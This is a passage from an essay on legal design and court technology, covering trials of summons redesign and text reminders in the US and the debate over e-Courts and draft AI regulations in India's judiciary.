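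The design process itself also needs testing. Lupica and Grant ask whether a workshop with sticky notes teaches designers anything that ordinary interviews would not, and whether the people who volunteer for workshops resemble those who don't. The second question is difficult for de Souza because the people he most wants to include, such as workers on long shifts, may be the least able to attend.

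Evidence is lacking partly because few lawyers are trained in empirical research, courts short of money may fear a bad result, and funders often pay for a product but not for a study of it. In his article, De Souza asks developers to evaluate legal tech before they present it as a solution, but he does not ask for equivalent proof that legal design works.

### Trials of a redesigned form and text reminders

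There is good evidence about remedies for one small problem, missed court dates. People in the United States who miss a court date can be arrested, even when the original offence was trivial. In New York City in 2015, about 40 per cent of people with a summons for a low-level offence, such as disorderly conduct or having an open container of alcohol, missed their date, which was about 100,000 people. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) tested two cheap remedies.

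The first was a new summons form. The old one put the court date at the bottom, below details of the officer, and mentioned the arrest warrant only on the back. The new one put the date and place at the top and a warning in bold on the front. Police officers switched forms at different times, as they used up their old pads or received new ones, so the researchers could compare the last people to get the old form from an officer with the first to get the new one. With the old form, 47 per cent of people missed their court date. The new form cut that by 6.2 percentage points, or about 13 per cent.

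A separate online experiment with 725 New Yorkers suggests why. Of those shown the new form, 38 per cent could recall the court date shortly afterwards, compared with 19 per cent of those shown the old one.

The second remedy was to send three text messages in the week before the hearing. Among 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number, 37.9 per cent of those who received no messages missed court. Messages reduced that rate by 8 percentage points, or 21 per cent. The most effective set, which combined a warning about the consequences with a prompt to plan the day, reduced it by 9.9 points. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and the messages together prevented at least 30,000 arrest warrants in about three years.

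Trials elsewhere had mixed results, and it was unclear whether reminders also kept people out of jail. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of whom faced serious charges. Half received reminders, in Spanish or Vietnamese if needed.

| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
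|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant at first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed over a missed date | 6.2% | 4.8% |

On these figures, the county would have to send reminders to about 70 clients to keep one of them out of jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put the running cost at about 60 cents per case, so reminding all 70 would cost around 40 dollars.

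The new summons form is good evidence for de Souza's first level. A better layout kept thousands of people from becoming liable to arrest, without a change in the law or new software. The study also illustrates his framing phase. Officials had treated missed dates as defiance and relied on penalties, but the researchers asked whether people had simply overlooked or forgotten the date. The researchers name the mayor's office, the police and the court administration as partners, and did not make defendants co-designers. Usability can therefore help people even when the more ambitious levels are missing.

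The text messages are harder to reconcile with De Souza's critique. They are a generic technical fix, cheap and easy to copy, and they work, which disproves any general claim that modest technical fixes fail. He does not quite make that claim, since he objects to generic answers to *fundamental* barriers, and forgetting a date is not one. But his article gives no example of a simple technical fix that succeeded, and a reader could easily take the broader claim from it.

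The results support his distinction between small and fundamental barriers. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that reminders may do nothing for people who lack transport or childcare, or who cannot leave work. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports a trial in which reminders had no effect on homeless defendants. Only 35 per cent of those assigned a message received it, and even they were not significantly more likely to come to court. In New York, only about 11 per cent of people gave the police a phone number, and the share was lower in neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents.

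In New York, though, the messages reduced missed dates by 12.5 points among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points among everyone else. Among people who could be reached, they therefore helped most in the places where de Souza would expect exclusion to be worst.

Neither remedy affected who received a summons. More than half of the summonses went to people in the poorest 30 per cent of the city's census tracts, and Fishbane and colleagues say that nudges cannot repair such disparities. Morozov worried that a cheap fix would replace a more expensive reform. These trials did not measure whether sending reminders made officials less willing to question whether an open can of beer should lead to an arrest warrant.

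## The dispute over technology in India's courts

More than 56 million cases were pending in India's courts in November 2026, according to IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026), and the country is short of judges. Many judges spend part of the day writing down testimony by hand or dictating it to a typist. D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said that month that it was a tragedy for judges to spend their time on the work that should least occupy them.

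Chandrachud used to chair the Supreme Court's eCommittee, which oversees e-Courts, the national programme to digitise the courts. He now thinks that "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one", meaning transcription, translation, listing cases for hearing and spotting procedural defects in new filings. He wants people to verify every citation, translation and research result that AI produces, and a judge to make the decision and give the reasons.

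Adalat AI, a grant-funded non-profit, makes a tool for the first of these jobs, turning courtroom speech into text. In October 2025 Kerala's High Court directed every court in the state to record witness depositions with it from November. *AI for Justice* (DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, 2026), a report commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme, found that courts in nine states were using Adalat AI by December 2025. Litigants could gain from this as much as judges do. A witness who has to return because the judge ran out of time may lose another day's wages, and an appeal court can read a typed record more easily than a handwritten one.

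The advocates have few measurements to offer, though. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that courts had not comprehensively assessed whether AI tools improve speed, accuracy or access to justice. Many pilots had no clear objective, end date or measure of success. Relieving judges of typing should help with the backlog, but nobody knows yet by how much.

### Justice as a service

The e-Courts programme began in 2005. Its first two phases, with budgets of about 6.4 billion and 16.7 billion rupees, put computers, networks and case-management software into the courts. The cabinet approved 72.1 billion rupees for Phase III over four years from 2023, according to the Prime Minister's Office, which describes the phase's philosophy as "access and inclusion".

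The eCommittee of the Supreme Court of India drew up the 2021 draft of *Digital Courts Vision & Roadmap* with three outside organisations: Agami, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and DAKSH, which studies court delays. The committee proposed that the judiciary stop trying to build every service itself and instead provide shared platforms, data standards and open interfaces on which others could develop services. A litigant would be able to file a case from anywhere at any hour. The committee reasoned that users' needs were too varied, and changed too fast, for the old approach. It wrote that the administration of justice "must not just remain as a sovereign function" but should also become a service, which courts would provide along with public, private and citizen groups.

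De Souza opposed this in print within months. De Souza, Aithala and John (2021) subtitled their policy paper, *The Supreme Court of India's vision for e-Courts*, "The need to retain justice ...", so they did not object to the word "service" itself. In his 2022 article, de Souza added that new products for running courts had made the judiciary more dependent on private actors.

He had also signed a joint letter to the eCommittee, on behalf of Justice Adda, with lawyers and digital rights activists. Mathew quotes it at length in *Supreme Court's draft vision for Phase III of e-courts*. The signatories accepted that paying fees and filing papers might be services, but denied that pleadings, hearings and decisions were merely services, and accused the drafters of confusing the two. The draft had compared courts with an instant payment system, but a person whose liberty is at stake wants a judge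 to think about the case, which may take time. The signatories also objected to the draft's aim of "dispute mitigation", which they thought meant discouraging people from going to court because the state was unlikely to pay for more courts.

The final text, the eCommittee, Supreme Court of India's *Digital Courts Vision & Roadmap* (2022), differs on the contested point. It states that "dispute resolution" must evolve from a sovereign function into a service. The committee qualified this by adding that courts take part "in discharge of their sovereign function of justice administration" and that the other providers work "alongside courts".

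This change is a concession on principle. The draft's sentence could be read as covering the work of judges, while the final version's describes little that is new, since private mediators and arbitrators have long resolved disputes in India. The committee had asked for comments by 31 May 2021, and several groups sent them, including the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation. The change cannot be credited to de Souza or any other single critic.

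Much of what the signatories disliked survived in the final plan. It still relies on outside developers and provides for a National Judicial Technology Council, whose outside members the signatories feared would have conflicts of interest. It also calls for courts, police and prisons to share data, which the signatories had asked the Supreme Court to prevent because they expected it to produce profiles of citizens. The new wording protects judges' authority to decide cases but does little about who owns the systems they use.

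### Who builds the courts' software

Indian courts get their AI tools from several kinds of supplier, and the table gives examples from DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab's research.

| Supplier | Tool or project |
|---|---|
| National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency | AI Saransh, which summarises documents |
| Supreme Court with government technical support | SUVAS, which translates judgments |
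| Indian Institute of Technology Madras | A tool to check Supreme Court filings for defects |
| ManCorp Innovation Labs, a private company | SUPACE, which helps Supreme Court judges examine legal material |
| TERES, a private company | Transcription in the Supreme Court and Karnataka |
| Adalat AI, a non-profit | Transcription and translation in district courts |

Private suppliers often approach judges and registrars personally, offer a demonstration and begin a free pilot, which may continue for months. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab heard of one judicial officer who bought an AI tool with money budgeted for computer equipment. They warn that a company may give away a basic version to make a court dependent on it, then charge for upgrades or better security. They base this warning on common business practice and experience elsewhere, not on what has happened in Indian courts.

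The forecast is plausible partly because courts have little money for AI. Phase III sets aside about 536 million rupees for AI and blockchain together, less than 1 per cent of its budget. Some courts say they prefer free tools, since the supplier can charge lawyers and law firms instead. A court that uses such a tool relies on a company whose paying customers argue cases before that court.

DAKSH helped to write the 2021 vision, and Leah Verghese of DAKSH worked on both documents. Some of the evidence for de Souza's worry about dependence therefore comes from people who supported opening the system to outside developers. They still favour technology in the courts, but want AI adopted under better rules, with contracts that protect data and with assessments of each tool before and after it goes into use.

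Even formal tenders can omit safeguards. When the Supreme Court sought bids for transcription software in May 2023, it barred the supplier from sharing data with third parties and required human oversight and yearly training, but it did not ask bidders to show that their training data were free of bias. A Karnataka notice of November 2024, for software to translate judgments into Kannada, was one page long.

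Public suppliers have drawbacks too. Some of the people DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab interviewed said that SUVAS was less accurate than private tools. The National Informatics Centre also belongs to a ministry, so replacing a private company with a state agency would make the courts depend less on the market and more on the executive. The government is a party to many cases, and a judge hearing a claim against it might find that dependence worse. De Souza's distinction between public and private does not fully account for this problem. Kerala's High Court has a third option, its own information technology directorate, but it still chose an outside tool for depositions.

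### Who can use a digital court

In August 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau reported that 4,519 courts had electronic filing. The draft vision put the total at about 19,000 courts, while DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab count roughly 8,300 court establishments, some of which contain several courts. Electronic filing has reached about a quarter of the system if the government was counting individual courts, or a little over half if it was counting establishments. The same release lists video links at 7,553 establishments, but that figure includes jails and hospitals.

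These figures describe equipment but don't show whether litigants can use it. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R wrote *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* for the Alternative Law Forum, a group that gives subsidised legal help. They say that some of their clients cannot read and struggle with basic phone functions, and they suspect that such a person may find it more dignified to deal with a clerk than with an algorithm. They offer no numbers, but they are lawyers describing their own practice, and they see the people de Souza worries about.

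The planners intended centres called e-Sewa Kendras to help people without good digital access file a case or look up its progress. In 2021 there was one at each High Court and at one district court in each state, so most villagers had to travel far to reach one. The final plan adds a help desk that people can telephone, and lets them ask for a copy of a judgment by post. It also reserves "virtual courts", where a case can run online from filing to judgment, mostly for simple matters such as traffic fines, small money claims and divorces by mutual consent.

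Many courts that accept electronic filing still demand hard copies, according to DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab. This keeps a route open for people who are offline, but everyone who files online has to file twice. Officials who measure progress by counting digital filings would miss this extra work.

Kerala's 24x7 ON Court ("open and networked"), which began work in Kollam in November 2024, is a better test of de Souza's remedy because it changed procedure and software together. It hears complaints about bounced cheques, and the parties can file documents and take steps in the case online at any hour. De Souza wants designers to rework a legal service's rules as well as its interface, and in that respect the ON Court comes closer to his standard than software added to an old procedure.

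It is harder to say whether the court meets the rest of the standard. Passing a bad cheque can be a crime in India, with a sentence of up to two years. The complainant, often a lender, chooses to bring the case and benefits from a faster one. The accused may be in debt and have no lawyer, and did not choose to be there. De Souza argues that designers must consider this person too. The number of cases closed is a poor measure of whether they have. It would be more useful to know whether the accused understood the summons, managed to take part without a lawyer, and agreed to settlements they could afford.

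### Tools that only assist the judge

Supporters of court AI respond to most of these criticisms by arguing that nobody in India proposes to let software decide cases. If AI only helps, they say, its mistakes are like a clerk's typing errors, which don't threaten the rule of law.

The answer works fairly well for transcription. Witnesses do not need a smartphone or any skill for Adalat AI to record their testimony, so the objection about exclusion mostly does not apply. The judge and the lawyers heard the words and can correct the text immediately. But an appeal court will read the written deposition, and under the joint letter's own distinction the hearing belongs to the core of justice. If the software makes more mistakes with some accents or dialects, witnesses who cannot read the transcript are the least able to notice. The safeguards also vary by court. TERES supplies the Supreme Court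 with human-checked transcripts for its Constitution Bench cases, which concern major constitutional questions, while Karnataka uses the service without that check.

Legal research is a harder case. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) explains that neither the judge nor the parties can tell how SUPACE ranked the precedents it draws to a judge's attention. Chandrachud's rule that a person must verify every result will catch a judgment that does not exist, but not a relevant one that the software left out. A judge could repeat the search by hand, but then the tool would save no time. SUPACE was still experimental in November 2026, so courts have time to study this problem.

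Some judges already use AI without waiting for official tools. In 2025 a civil judge in Bengaluru cited two Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and lawyers on appeal suggested that AI was the source. In a 2024 UNESCO survey of judges and other court professionals from many countries, 44 per cent of respondents had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent had received any training or information about it. This does not fit de Souza's picture of an institution that buys technology too eagerly, because individual judges with too much work picked up free chatbots while their institutions had no policy. A court that refuses to adopt an approved tool may see more of this unofficial use.

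### The draft AI regulations of 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court published draft rules for the use of AI in every Indian court and tribunal. Its AI committee, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, prepared them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. Under the draft, AI may only assist, and judges alone decide questions of law and fact. Each row of the table below pairs a permitted use with a forbidden one in a similar area.

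| Permitted, with human oversight | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Listing cases and ranking their priority | Scoring a person's flight risk, credibility or chance of reoffending |
| Legal research and preparing briefs | Reaching a judgment or finding by AI alone |
| Transcription and translation | Using an unexplainable system that materially affects a party's rights |
| Anonymising judgments for publication | Training AI on personal data without approval |
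| Monitoring backlogs and court performance | Continuous surveillance of judges, lawyers or litigants, unless a law authorises it |

Under the Supreme Court's draft regulations, lawyers may use AI to prepare pleadings and evidence but must tell the court when they do (Bar and Bench, *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*).

The ban on risk scores would keep systems like COMPAS out of Indian courts, which addresses the most serious of de Souza's examples from criminal justice. It does not cover the predictive policing he criticised in Delhi, because the rules govern courts.

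The first permitted use in the table carries more risk than it appears to, because the order in which a court hears cases can decide how long somebody stays in jail before a bail hearing. The signatories of the 2021 letter had already asked how scheduling software would recognise urgent cases about life and liberty. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab give the example of a program that moves some cases forward based on a litigant's age, gender or profession, and so pushes everyone else back. They use it to argue that listing foreseeable risks is not enough and that courts should also start from the rights a tool might affect. In the same discussion, they cite a 2024 article by de Souza whose title, "AI and the Indian Judiciary: The Need for a Rights-based Approach", suggests a similar argument.

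Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object most strongly to Regulation 16, which creates a "presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption". Courts would have to look for opportunities to use AI, and an officer who refused or restricted its use would have to record the reasons. Mrudula and Harikrishnan argue that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because nobody has shown that AI improves justice in Indian courts. They want the court to withdraw the regulation, study how judges and staff already use AI, run pilots in a few places and publish an independent assessment before going further.

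Regulation 16 is the clearest case of legal tech solutionism in the Indian material. Under it, officials are asked to start with a tool and look for a use, the reverse of de Souza's method. The Supreme Court could reply that approved and audited tools are safer than the chatbots judges already use in private. That is a good reason to offer the tools, but it hardly explains why judges who prefer to work without them should have to justify that.

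Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R identify accountability as the other large gap. The draft does not clearly specify what happens when someone breaks the rules or an AI system harms a litigant. It leaves the court and its supplier to divide liability in their contract, which the litigant has no part in negotiating. The general principles include explainability "where appropriate", but litigants get no right to an explanation. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R also fear that private companies, some of them foreign, will gradually take control of the systems judges depend on, and they want public institutions to build the important ones. Civil society groups and the people affected have no guaranteed place in the new committees.

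The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, whose members file cases in that court, also urged caution, as LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported in July. By then the court had extended the deadline for comments on the draft from 20 June to 15 July.

In late November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran described the rules as still a draft. Once the Supreme Court issues the final version, the Chief Justice of India will decide when it takes effect in the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice will decide when it takes effect in the courts below it, according to IndiaLaw's *Human Primacy in the Age of Algorithms*. Until then, litigants depend on whatever their own High Court has decided. As of February 2026, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab knew of only one High Court, Kerala's, that had issued a policy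 on AI.
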